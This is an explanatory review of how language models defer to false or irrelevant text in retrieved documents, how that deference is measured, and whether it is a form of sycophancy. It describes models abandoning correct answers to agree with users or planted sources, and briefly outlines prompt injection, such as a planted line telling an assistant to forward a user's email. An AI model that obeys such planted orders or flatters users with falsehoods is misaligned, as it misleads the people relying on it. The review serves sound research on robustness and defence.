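# Deference to retrieved and injected text in language models: causes, effect of model size, and remedies

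## How retrieved text can override what a model knows

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast collection of text to predict what comes next. Training stores many facts in the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so the model can answer many factual questions from the question alone. Many products also search a collection of documents and give the model the results along with the question. This usually improves the answers, but a model that would have answered correctly by itself will often drop its answer when a document contains a false one.

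A model defers when it adopts a claim from the supplied text in place of the answer it would otherwise give. Designers of retrieval systems want a good deal of deference. Deference is undue when the claim's apparent support does not warrant the change, and most of the difficulty of the subject is in judging whether it does.

### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One network turned every passage into a list of numbers, a second network did the same for the user's question, and the search returned the five or ten passages whose numbers best matched the question's. A language model then read the question with each passage separately and averaged the results to write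 the answer. Current systems generally put all the passages into one prompt, and they may search the live web or a company's files, but the steps follow the same order.

The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question, the passages and whatever part of the answer it has already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

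P(answer | question, passages) = P(token 1 | question, passages) × P(token 2 | question, passages, token 1) × …

The model's weights and the retrieved passages both affect the probability of each token. Unless the model writes out a comparison, it has no separate step in which it recalls its own answer, finds the document's answer and chooses between them. Lewis and colleagues saw both influences when their system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. The passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the word "Sun". After the first token of the title, no particular passage had much influence, and the same language model could complete the title from its opening words without any documents.

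A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone. The usual test is to ask the question with no documents in the prompt. The context is all the text in the model's input when it answers, including retrieved documents, the results of tools such as search or a calculator, and the user's words.

A model's weights usually come from two stages of training. The first, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text and produces a base model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and suit human preferences, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind chat products. Some developers publish both versions, and Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use such pairs to isolate how the later training affects a model's reliance on memory. There is some reason to expect a difference, since a base model continues a text as it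 would probably go on, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to treat the text as a request.

### Warsaw and London

In a simple example of an override, a model that answers Warsaw when asked for the capital of Poland may answer London if the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" comes before the question. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) built 62,992 prompts on this pattern by pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others.

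Fouilhé and colleagues compare the probability of the memorised answer, given the prompt, with that of the answer in the context. Without the false sentence, Warsaw is more probable. The sentence overrides what the model knows when it makes the other answer more probable. The model's weights don't change, so it answers Warsaw again once the sentence is removed. Yu and colleagues also showed that a small change inside a model can affect which answer it gives. In one small model, they altered the output of a single attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones, and the share of answers that followed the false sentence rose to 88%.

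Whether "London" is a mistake depends on the purpose of the prompt. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their format is ambiguous, and a person who saw that sentence and question on a worksheet might well take them for a reading exercise. The mistake is clearer in a RAG system, where a user wants to know the capital of Poland, the search returns a passage with a false claim, and the model presents that claim as fact even though it would have answered correctly without the passage.

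Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, reproduced this situation with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then had Llama write false explanations in the tone of an encyclopedia and placed three of them in the prompt. The study counted overrides only on questions the model had first answered correctly, since an error on any other could be due to ignorance. GPT-4o lost 56.8% of its correct answers and Llama lost 56.3%.

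Taken alone, those figures overstate the effect of the falsehoods. With three passages from Wikipedia, which should have been accurate, GPT-4o still lost 37.8% of its correct answers and Llama lost 41.7%. Yigit-Sert suspects that the automatically chosen passages contained noise or incomplete evidence. The difference between the two conditions is a fairer estimate of the harm from false content. It is about 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama, based on a few dozen questions each.

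Newer models are not obviously better at resisting false text. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates include many questions that the models could not answer alone, where relying on the document is reasonable (GPT-5.5 got 62% right without the sentence). A variant of the experiment, in which the prompt also reminded the model of its earlier answer, gives separate rates for questions the model had answered correctly. On those, Claude still switched to the false answer 93.2% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.2% and Gemini 96.2%. Two models with public weights switched less often, DeepSeek V3 on 77.5% of these questions and Llama 4 Maverick on 56.6%.

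The bare sentence is ambiguous in the same way as Yu and colleagues' format, so these numbers are better evidence of how little text it takes to override a model's answer than of how often a user would be misled. The models could also still use the answers they had learned in training. When Jeripity Venkata told them to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini adopted the false answer in only 6% to 12% of cases.

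Laboratory tests probably also exaggerate how common such clashes are. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports a comparison between artificial test sets and evidence that real searches returned for fact-checking. Contradictions between document and memory were rare in the real evidence. That matters less when someone writes a page to mislead, because they create the contradiction deliberately.

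### Document, memory and the conflicts between them

In the Polish example, a document contradicts the model's weights. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls this context-memory conflict. The survey distinguishes this from inter-context conflict, in which pieces of the context contradict each other, and from intra-memory conflict, in which the weights are inconsistent. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) adopts the same scheme to classify contradictions between an AI agent's stored memories and its written procedures.

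Documents contradict each other when a search for Poland's capital returns one passage that names Warsaw and another that names London. The model has to choose between them even if its weights favour neither. If its weights do favour one, that preference can decide the answer, and the conflict between documents is also a conflict between a document and the model's memory. In Yigit-Sert's experiment, GPT-4o lost 41.9% of its correct answers when given one false passage alongside two accurate ones. This was only four points more than it lost with no false passage, so the accurate passages seem to have prevented most of the harm.

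Even without a retrieved document, a model's memory can be inconsistent, so that it answers a question one way and a paraphrase of it another way. According to *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), the main cause is conflicting information in the training data. This inconsistency is unlikely for a fact such as the capital of Poland. Augenstein's group expects it more for facts that change over time or that people dispute.

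Undue deference to a document over memory is harder to study because a model's memory can be inconsistent. A model asked a question once may answer correctly only because of the phrasing. If its answer changes after it reads a false passage, it may already have been close to answering differently. Which passages conflict with memory also varies between models. A false passage contradicts GPT-4o's memory on 74 of Yigit-Sert's questions but Llama's on only 49. Because of such differences, Xu and colleagues advise experimenters to select test questions separately for each model.

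### Planted instructions and irrelevant text

Suppose the retrieved page about Poland contains, instead of a false capital, a line telling the assistant to forward the user's email to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection, and it succeeds when the model obeys an order from someone with no right to give one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the attack to a basic property of current language models, which enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. A false passage arguably works for a similar reason, since it reaches the model through the same stream of text as everything else. However, the passage contains a claim rather than an order, and the harm comes when the model accepts it. Such a claim is called injected content when an experimenter, an attacker or a faulty source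 has placed it in the context.

Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read a question together with the retrieved text and flag planted instructions. The model caught 99.4% of the attacks in the paper's own test set. It caught almost none of the attacks in PoisonedRAG, which are fluent passages with invented facts, because they contained no instructions to flag.

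Irrelevant text can also disturb an answer. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) contrasts two sentences. "George Eliot died in the city of Atlanta" contradicts what a model has learned about the novelist, who died in London. "Carl Sagan works at Cornell University" has no bearing on Eliot, so a model that answers a question about her wrongly after this sentence has not taken the wrong answer from it. The effect may be large. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models did not give their trained answers in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained extra text, whether or not it was relevant.

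A test of deference must therefore record which wrong answer the model gives. If the model reads that the capital of Poland is London and answers Kraków, it is wrong but has not deferred to the text. Yigit-Sert's loss figures count any incorrect answer, so some of the losses under clean passages may come from this kind of distraction rather than deference.

### Why a model should defer at all

A model that always kept its own answer would be immune to false passages, but it would gain nothing from retrieval. Lewis and colleagues presented deference as an advantage of their design. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each post, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. With the 2016 copy it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly.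 When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Replacing the documents had changed the answers without retraining, and a falsified copy of Wikipedia would presumably have changed them nearly as effectively.

Retrieval also supplies facts that are too rare for a model to have learned reliably. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) wrote 14,000 questions about people, places and works of widely varying fame. On the 4,000 most obscure, a version of GPT-3 scored 19% and a far smaller model 16%, so greater size helped very little. A model smaller than both did better than GPT-3 on these questions when given a retrieved paragraph. On famous subjects, retrieval could lower the accuracy of large models because the paragraph misled them. Mallen and colleagues proposed searching only when the subject was obscure enough. This protects well-known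 facts from bad documents but not obscure ones, because the rule doesn't take the quality of the passage into account.

Later models know much more but still have gaps that documents can fill. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions about facts such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. The best model at the time scored 55.6 out of 100 without search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models both from memory and with a search tool. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The memory and search tests used different questions, so the gaps between scores are only a rough guide to how much search adds.

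Xu and colleagues say that a document and a model's memory can conflict either because the memory is out of date or because the document is misinformation. The model should trust the document in the first case and its memory in the second. Xu and colleagues criticise many proposed remedies for ignoring this difference and pushing models towards one source or the other. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the prompt alone, because in both the text contradicts the model's weights. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that learned during training that Argentina were football's world champions, and then reads that Spain beat them in the 2026 final. That model should change its answer. The sentence about London contradicts the weights in the same way, so to treat it differently a model has to draw on other knowledge, such as the fact that capitals change far less often than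 football's world champions.

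## How deference is measured

To measure deference, experimenters usually start by asking a model a set of questions without any documents. They then repeat the questions it answered correctly, this time with a false passage in the prompt, and count how many answers become wrong. This count depends heavily on which answers they treat as known to the model and on what else changes between the two prompts.

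### Three rates

The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong once the prompt contains a misleading claim. The resistance rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model keeps, so the two rates sum to 100%. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects when the source is right.

Flip rate = correct answers that turn wrong after a false claim ÷ answers correct without it

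Resistance rate = correct answers kept after a false claim ÷ answers correct without it = 1 − flip rate

Correction rate = wrong answers replaced by the right one after a true claim ÷ answers wrong without it

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, call the resistance rate PAR+ and the correction rate SDR+. They also measure how often a model replaces a correct answer with the one the source asserts (SDR−) and how often it switches to some other answer. If a model reads that the capital of Poland is London and changes its answer from Warsaw to Kraków, it has flipped, but the change doesn't count toward SDR−. Some studies report only switches to the asserted answer, so their figures will be somewhat lower than a flip rate for the same model.

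One rate is not enough to measure deference. Suppose three models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without documents. The experimenter then gives each model false passages on the 60 questions it got right and true passages on the other 40.

| Invented model | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Flip rate | Resistance rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
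| Stubborn | 48 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Compliant | 12 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 80% | 20% | 90% |

The discerning and stubborn models have the same flip rate, but only the discerning model is worth connecting to a search engine. If every passage were true and no correct answers became wrong, the discerning model would get 92 of the 100 questions right, while the stubborn model would get 64, barely more than it got without the passages. The correction rate alone is no better a guide, because it ranks the compliant model first.

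Adding the two rates gives a rough check of whether a model follows true passages more often than false ones. A model that followed 70% of passages, whether true or false, would have a resistance rate of 30% and a correction rate of 70%. Any model that follows true and false passages equally often totals 100%, leaving aside third answers. The discerning model totals 160%, the compliant one 110% and the stubborn one 90%. A model can total well above 100% without judging the passages, because it might keep the answers it is surest of, which are more often right.

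Li and colleagues sort models by whether each rate reaches 50%. They call a model selective if both rates do, impressionable if only the correction rate does, rigid if only the resistance rate does, and unreliable if neither does. Most of the 27 models they tested were impressionable. The threshold for "selective" is low, since a model that accepted each passage at random with a 50% chance would just meet it.

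In practice, raising one rate often lowers the other. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), 23 models answered questions after reading that several other models all disagreed with them. One published remedy, a prompt called Reflection, raised the resistance rate by 7.9 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but lowered the correction rate by 15.3 points. An experiment in which the other models were always wrong would have recorded only the gain in resistance.

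### Did the model know the answer?

One correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge, especially on a multiple-choice test. A model that has learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions and picks at random among four options on the rest will get about ten more right. The experimenter then counts about 70 answers as known, but about one in seven of those is a guess that almost anything could change.

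Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses made up about 12% of the correct answers on MMLU and as many as 57% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. To see how much this mattered, they measured how often answers switched to the wrong one when four models dissented, counting only answers that had not changed when one model dissented. This filter lowered the share that switched from 22.8% to 14.7% on MMLU and from 54.8% to 34.4% on GPQA. The filtered figures are probably too low, because the filter also removes answers that a model knew but gave up easily.

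A better filter tests the model without any pressure. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, had each model answer every question 20 times in its own words and dropped the questions it never got right. One correct answer was enough to pass, but the typical question that passed had 19. They also required the model to prefer the true answer when shown it alongside the false one.

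If a measure of deference includes questions the model can't answer correctly on its own, it counts some ordinary errors as deference. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, told models that another source, such as an expert or another AI assistant, had chosen a particular wrong option. GPT-5.4 picked that option in 21.4% of all valid trials, but in only 10.1% of those on questions it had answered correctly without the claim.

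### A flip as a threshold event

Even when a model knows the answer, it may know it more or less firmly. De Marez and colleagues measure this with the truth margin, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the true answer and to a false rival before it reads any misleading claim:

S₀ = log P(true) − log P(false)

The logarithm is the natural one. S₀ is zero when the model gives both answers equal probability, and positive when it favours the truth. A misleading claim changes the margin to a new value, Sₜ, and the push is the distance it has moved towards the false answer:

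push = S₀ − Sₜ

The model flips when the push exceeds S₀, because the margin then drops below zero and the false answer becomes the more probable one.

Suppose the model assigns 80% probability to the true answer and 20% to the false one. The margin is log(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1.39. A push of 2 lowers it to −0.61, which corresponds to 35% for the true answer and 65% for the false one, so the model's answer flips. If the model had started at 95% and 5%, the margin would have been 2.94. The same push would have lowered it to 0.94, or 72% for the true answer, and the model's answer would not have changed.

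The flip rate doesn't count the second case, although the claim moved the model just as far. It also depends on the choice of questions. A push of 2 flips every answer where the model gave the truth a probability below about 88%, so a model will look steadier on a test with many easy questions than on a hard test. Two models can also have the same flip rate for different reasons, one because its margins are small and the other because false claims push it further. De Marez and colleagues use this distinction to analyse the effect of size across 56 models.

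The threshold is sharp only if the model always gives its most probable answer. Many systems instead sample answers according to their probabilities. In the second example, such a system would give the false answer about 28% of the time after the push, even though the true answer was still more probable. The experimenter also needs a specific false answer to compare with the true one, and access to the model's probabilities. If the probabilities aren't available, the experimenter can estimate them from repeated answers to the same question.

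### From no false passages to three

Yigit-Sert's experiment follows the basic test closely, and its details show how hard the result can be to interpret. Yigit-Sert chose questions at random from those with a clear, one-sentence factual answer. The first prompt told the model to use only its own knowledge. The second told it to use three retrieved passages, to choose the most reliable information if they conflicted, and to answer concisely.

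To make the clean passages, Yigit-Sert searched Wikipedia for each question together with its correct answer and kept the first three or four sentences of the best-matching paragraphs. To make the false passages, Yigit-Sert gave Llama the correct answer and instructed it to write passages that contradicted the answer subtly but meaningfully. Each question then appeared with zero, one, two or three false passages, in shuffled order.

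The study's measure, the parametric override rate, is a flip rate as defined above. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4o: correct answers lost | Llama-3.1-8B: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 28 of 74 (0.378) | 20 of 48 (0.417) |
| Two clean, one false | 31 of 74 (0.419) | 23 of 48 (0.479) |
| One clean, two false | 34 of 74 (0.459) | 28 of 48 (0.583) |
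| Three false | 42 of 74 (0.568) | 27 of 48 (0.563) |

Llama's rates fit a total of 48 questions, although according to the text it answered 49 correctly without documents. One question seems to be missing, which makes little difference to the rates. But the sample is so small that a single answer makes Llama appear slightly more robust to three false passages than to two.

With three false passages, the excess over the clean condition is 0.190 for GPT-4o and 0.146 for Llama, or only 14 and 7 questions. The rates are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of roughly 11 points either side of GPT-4o's 0.568 and 14 points either side of Llama's 0.563. Yigit-Sert did find a statistically significant difference in accuracy across the four conditions for both models (p = 0.004 and p = 0.003), so the mix of passages mattered, but the test doesn't show which conditions differed or by how much.

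The expected answer to one question, the surname of a Republican politician and businessman called Donald, is Rumsfeld. The model answered Rumsfeld from memory and with clean passages, but Trump after three false ones. Its answer for the number of neurons in the human brain changed from 86 billion to 97 billion. It still placed the founding of Harvard before Newton's laws of motion when all three passages were false.

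Yigit-Sert also graded how confidently the models worded their mistakes. A hedged or uncertain answer scored 0, a neutral one 1 and an assertive one 2. Confidence inflation is the average score of the wrong answers in one condition minus the average score of the wrong answers with clean passages:

confidence inflation = mean confidence of errors with false passages − mean confidence of errors with clean passages

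The measure rose from 1.165 with one false passage to 1.607 with three for GPT-4o, and from 0.873 to 1.591 for Llama. Yigit-Sert concludes that misinformation makes models wrong more often and more assertive about their errors.

These scores also help explain the surprisingly high losses with clean passages. Since no answer can score above 2, a rise of 1.607 means that GPT-4o's errors with clean passages averaged at most 0.393. At least 17 of those 28 errors must have scored 0, meaning the answers were hedged, perhaps because the passages did not settle the question and the prompt had told the model to use them. By the same arithmetic, at least 34 of the 42 errors with three false passages were neutral or assertive.

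The excess over clean may therefore understate the harm from false content, because it subtracts one kind of error from another. GPT-4o made at most 11 neutral or assertive errors with clean passages and at least 34 with false ones. The difference is at least 31 percentage points of its 74 known answers, compared with an excess over clean of 19. For Llama, the difference is at least 29 points, compared with 15.

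This reasoning depends on Yigit-Sert's hand labels for the correctness and confidence of the answers, and the paper reports no measure of agreement with a second reader. Readers can disagree about whether an answer is hedged or neutral, and sometimes about whether it is vague or wrong. Knowing which passages the model saw may also affect how a grader judges its answers.

The experiment has no condition in which the model answers again without documents. Some of the 28 lost answers might have been lost anyway.

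### Answers that change without a false claim

The standard procedure first discards the questions that the model gets wrong. A question that the model gets right 70% of the time will often pass this step, but the model will get it wrong 30% of the time when asked again, even with nothing changed. The procedure counts those errors as flips. It misses changes from wrong to right because it doesn't ask the discarded questions again.

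Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured how much answers change when the added text contains no information at all. They put about 10,000 tokens of invented words, made of random letters, in front of questions from four benchmarks. For each question they collected 20 answers without the text and 20 with it, spread over ten different versions of the nonsense. The change on question i is

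Δᵢ = accuracy with the irrelevant text − accuracy without it

The average of these changes was usually close to zero, so Zhang and colleagues also averaged their absolute values, a measure they call instability. A third measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop in accuracy on the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most. Instability and worst-tail degradation would both be above zero by chance alone, because 20 answers give only an approximate accuracy. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly drew simulated "with text" results from the answers without text, calculated how large these two measures were with no effect, and subtracted those amounts.

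On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average accuracy of Grok 4.20 without reasoning rose by only 0.1 points, but its instability was 5.4 points and it lost 21.4 points on the worst-hit tenth of questions. On GPQA, Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points on average and 53.2 points on the worst-hit tenth. Random web pages had similar effects to invented words. In the models that Zhang and colleagues tested with different lengths of text, even ten tokens of nonsense produced some instability.

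Answers tended to change more on questions where the model was already unsure, as the threshold account predicts, but the model's uncertainty hardly predicted whether the change would help or hurt. The affected questions also differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models on MMLU-Pro, so experimenters need a separate control for each model and can't rely on a standard list of fragile questions.

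The simplest control is a harmless sentence of about the same length as the misleading one. Ravikiran and Vohra used "This question was selected from an evaluation set." Accuracy was 49.9% with that sentence and 49.2% with no extra sentence, compared with 30.0% when the prompt said that an expert had chosen a wrong option. Adding a harmless sentence can't explain the large effect, but it could explain some of the small ones, such as the 1.3% of correct answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed when the prompt said that another AI assistant had chosen differently. Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often the harmless sentence moved a model to the same wrong option as the misleading one, and they acknowledge that they did not measure a noise floor for their low rates.

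The wrong answers themselves can supply a control. If a model is merely unstable, it should spread its errors over all the wrong options, whereas a model that defers should choose the one the claim names. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, use this idea to adjust a flip rate on medical exam questions. In their experiment a user suggests a wrong option, and a switch to any other wrong option counts as an erratic flip. With n options in total, their adjustment is

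C = (n − 1) ÷ (n − 2) × erratic flips ÷ all answers that moved away from the correct one

adjusted score = raw score − C ÷ (n − 1), or zero if that is negative

The raw score is the share of correct answers that switched to the suggested option. The first factor in C allows for random errors that happened to match the suggestion. In one test of a Llama model with a billion parameters, the raw score was 0.17, C was 0.49, and the adjusted score was 0.00, so the model apparently had not deferred.

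That conclusion is probably too strong. The formula subtracts one share from another even though their denominators differ: C is a share of the answers that changed, while the raw score is a share of all the initially correct answers. Judging by the published figures, about a quarter of the correct answers changed. Random errors would then account for about 4 of the 17 points, and the adjusted score would be around 0.13. Christophe and colleagues also point out that their method assumes random errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, although some wrong answers in a medical exam are more tempting than others.

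Other evidence suggests that most flips do follow the claim. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, when models abandoned an answer under unanimous pressure, between 84% and 89% of their new answers were exactly the one the other models had given. This was true even on SimpleQA, which offers no answer options, so a random error could have been almost anything. De Marez and colleagues added sentences that described the user, for instance as a professor, without endorsing an answer, and these flipped less than 1% of answers. Their test used short prompts and only two options, which may be why they found much less instability than Zhang and colleagues did.

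### Replays with one line deleted

A stricter control keeps everything in the prompt the same except the misleading words. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this with about 760,000 replays of short conversations in which a user challenges a model's answer. Each replay contains a question, the answer the model gave, one line from the user and a request to answer again. The matched control deletes the user's line and leaves the rest untouched. The effect of the line is the difference:

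effect = share of answers that change with the line − share that change without it

The second term can be large. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in as many as 26% of the control replays, where nobody had challenged it. A raw flip rate would have counted all of those changes as effects of pressure from the user.

Huang and Zhang also estimated how settled each model was on each of 240 moral questions by asking it the question 21 times beforehand. A user's contrary opinion was, on average, about 40 percentage points more likely to change the model's answer when its earlier answers had been split. But models had given the same answer all 21 times on most questions, so these questions still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most influenced by opinions.

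The paper subtitled *What a Flip Rate Hides* criticises the flip rate, which counts any change of answer and so does not distinguish corrections from capitulations. The paper's arithmetic problems have known solutions, which makes it possible to tell the two apart. When the user stated a contrary opinion fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a correct one. Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. Sonnet often wrote out a new calculation before changing its answer, but Haiku usually did not.

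The flip rate defined above avoids this confusion because it includes only answers that were correct at first. It therefore does not measure corrections, which need a separate rate.

A matched replay for retrieved documents would keep the passages the same and change only the false statement. Yigit-Sert instead compares clean passages from Wikipedia, which may or may not answer the question, with false explanations that a model wrote to address it directly. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the text's relevance rather than its truth.

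### Ordinary search results

These experiments all add a false claim, a challenge or filler. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 11 models with the results of ordinary Wikipedia searches. The study used two search methods, 5 to 100 documents per question, and 1,500 questions from three public collections. The documents appeared in ranked, reversed or shuffled order. Another language model graded the answers.

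Cao and colleagues' first measure, the no-degradation rate, is the share of trials in which the answer with documents is at least as good as the answer without them. The second is the share in which the answer with more documents is at least as good as the answer with any smaller number. The third is how consistent the results are when the documents are reordered. Every model scored above 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues call this surprisingly robust, in contrast with earlier work on artificial passages.

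The contrast is partly due to the choice of denominator. The no-degradation rate counts all questions, including those the model got wrong without documents, which can't get any worse. A model that knew nothing would therefore score 100%. On this scale, Llama would score about 80% with Yigit-Sert's clean passages, since it lost 20 answers out of 100 questions. With three false passages it would still score about 73%, although it lost more than half of the answers it had gotten right without documents. GPT-4o would score 72% and 58%, lower than Llama in both cases, mainly because it had more correct answers to lose. Cao and colleagues noticed this effect in their own results, where larger models sometimes had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones.

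Documents still caused Mistral Large to lose a correct answer on about 14% of all the questions, and its overall accuracy was lower with them than without them. If it had kept every answer it got right without documents, its accuracy would have been about 12 points higher.

The documents also differed in kind. Cao and colleagues deliberately left out planted falsehoods, so a typical bad document in their study failed to answer the question. Their results are good evidence that a Wikipedia search seldom causes a model to miss a question it could otherwise answer, but little evidence of what the same models would do if one of the retrieved documents were false.

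## Whether deference to documents is a form of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user seems to believe or want, at the expense of sound judgment. In one variety, factual sycophancy, the model endorses a false claim that it would otherwise reject, because the user appears to believe it. This closely resembles deference to a document, since in both cases the model would have answered correctly without the false statement in the prompt. If the two have the same cause, a remedy for one may work on the other and have the same side effects.

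### Training on human approval

The usual explanation of sycophancy starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. A second network, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to write responses that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose responses that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree.

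Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more polite, and a regression on these labels predicted which response people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

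They then tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an assistant from 2023, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive defence of the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the defence, but on the hardest misconceptions the defence scored higher 45% of the time.

Using this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model only to pick the best of several responses, the chosen responses repeated fewer mistakes. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, gives a more formal account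 of how preference training can strengthen sycophancy.

This explanation fits documents poorly. A retrieved page doesn't rate answers, and a user who asks for the capital of Poland presumably wants to hear Warsaw, whatever page the search returned. Raters may also reward answers that follow the supplied text, or a habit of agreeing with users may spread to everything else in the prompt. In either case, the behaviour would no longer depend on whose approval was at stake, and calling it sycophancy would add little to calling it deference. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) distinguishes the two and uses "contextual persuasion" for the influence of retrieved documents.

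### The argument from in-context updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, explain deference to users as one case of a more general process. In-context updating is the revision of an answer in the light of information in the context, whether or not the revision is warranted. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Models revise their answers when the context contains new information, and often they should.
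2. A false claim moves models even when it comes from someone other than the user, and it moves them further when the source seems more reliable.
3. A user's false claim moves models about as much when the user will never see the answer.
4. Some of the weights that support deference to users also support updating from other sources.

The conclusion is that factual sycophancy is in-context updating that gives a user's assertion more weight than its evidence justifies. The second and third premises describe behaviour that counts against approval as the main cause. The fourth is needed because two separate mechanisms could produce similar behaviour.

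### Friends, professors and lookup tools

To test the behavioural premises, Shapira and colleagues gave questions from MMLU-Pro to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They chose the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated most plausible, so that the tested models would be more likely to pick it.

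The first experiment varied who endorsed the wrong option: the user ("I believe the answer is…"), a friend of the user, a professor, a standard textbook, or several independent sources. All of them led models to abandon correct answers. Credible outside sources did so far more often than the user, and the user did so more often than the friend.

The second experiment kept the source anonymous and stated how often it had been right (20%, 50% or 90% of the time). Models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher, as expected if they treat a claim as evidence. Sycophancy is a hard way to explain this result, because a better record doesn't give a model more reason to please an anonymous source.

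The third experiment compared channels for delivering a wrong answer. When the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer, this was among the most effective ways to change the model's own answer. But most models shifted nearly as much when the user merely reported that the tool had returned it. A tool result therefore seems to influence a model mostly through its apparent value as evidence. In a model connected to a search engine, a sentence describing a lookup can have much of the same influence as a real lookup.

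Shapira and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user disagreed with a source. In one version, a university professor endorsed one wrong option and the user endorsed another. They repeated each question with the two options swapped, so that neither side gained from endorsing the more tempting one. When models changed their answers, they more often sided with the more credible source, in many cases by a large margin.

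These results do not rule out that a model agrees with the user because it expects the user to read the answer. To test this, Shapira and colleagues stated in some prompts that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in others that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions. A model that ignored who would read the answer would have produced the same result, so they added a second task in which the better choice depended on the audience. In one version, the choice RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way. They report that the models understood the audience condition and used it where it was relevant.

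The comparison is good evidence against calculated flattery but weaker evidence against the approval account as a whole. Both sets of prompts stated that only factual correctness would affect the score, so pleasing the user offered little benefit even when the user was watching. A habit learned from human approval could also persist when there is no approval to win.

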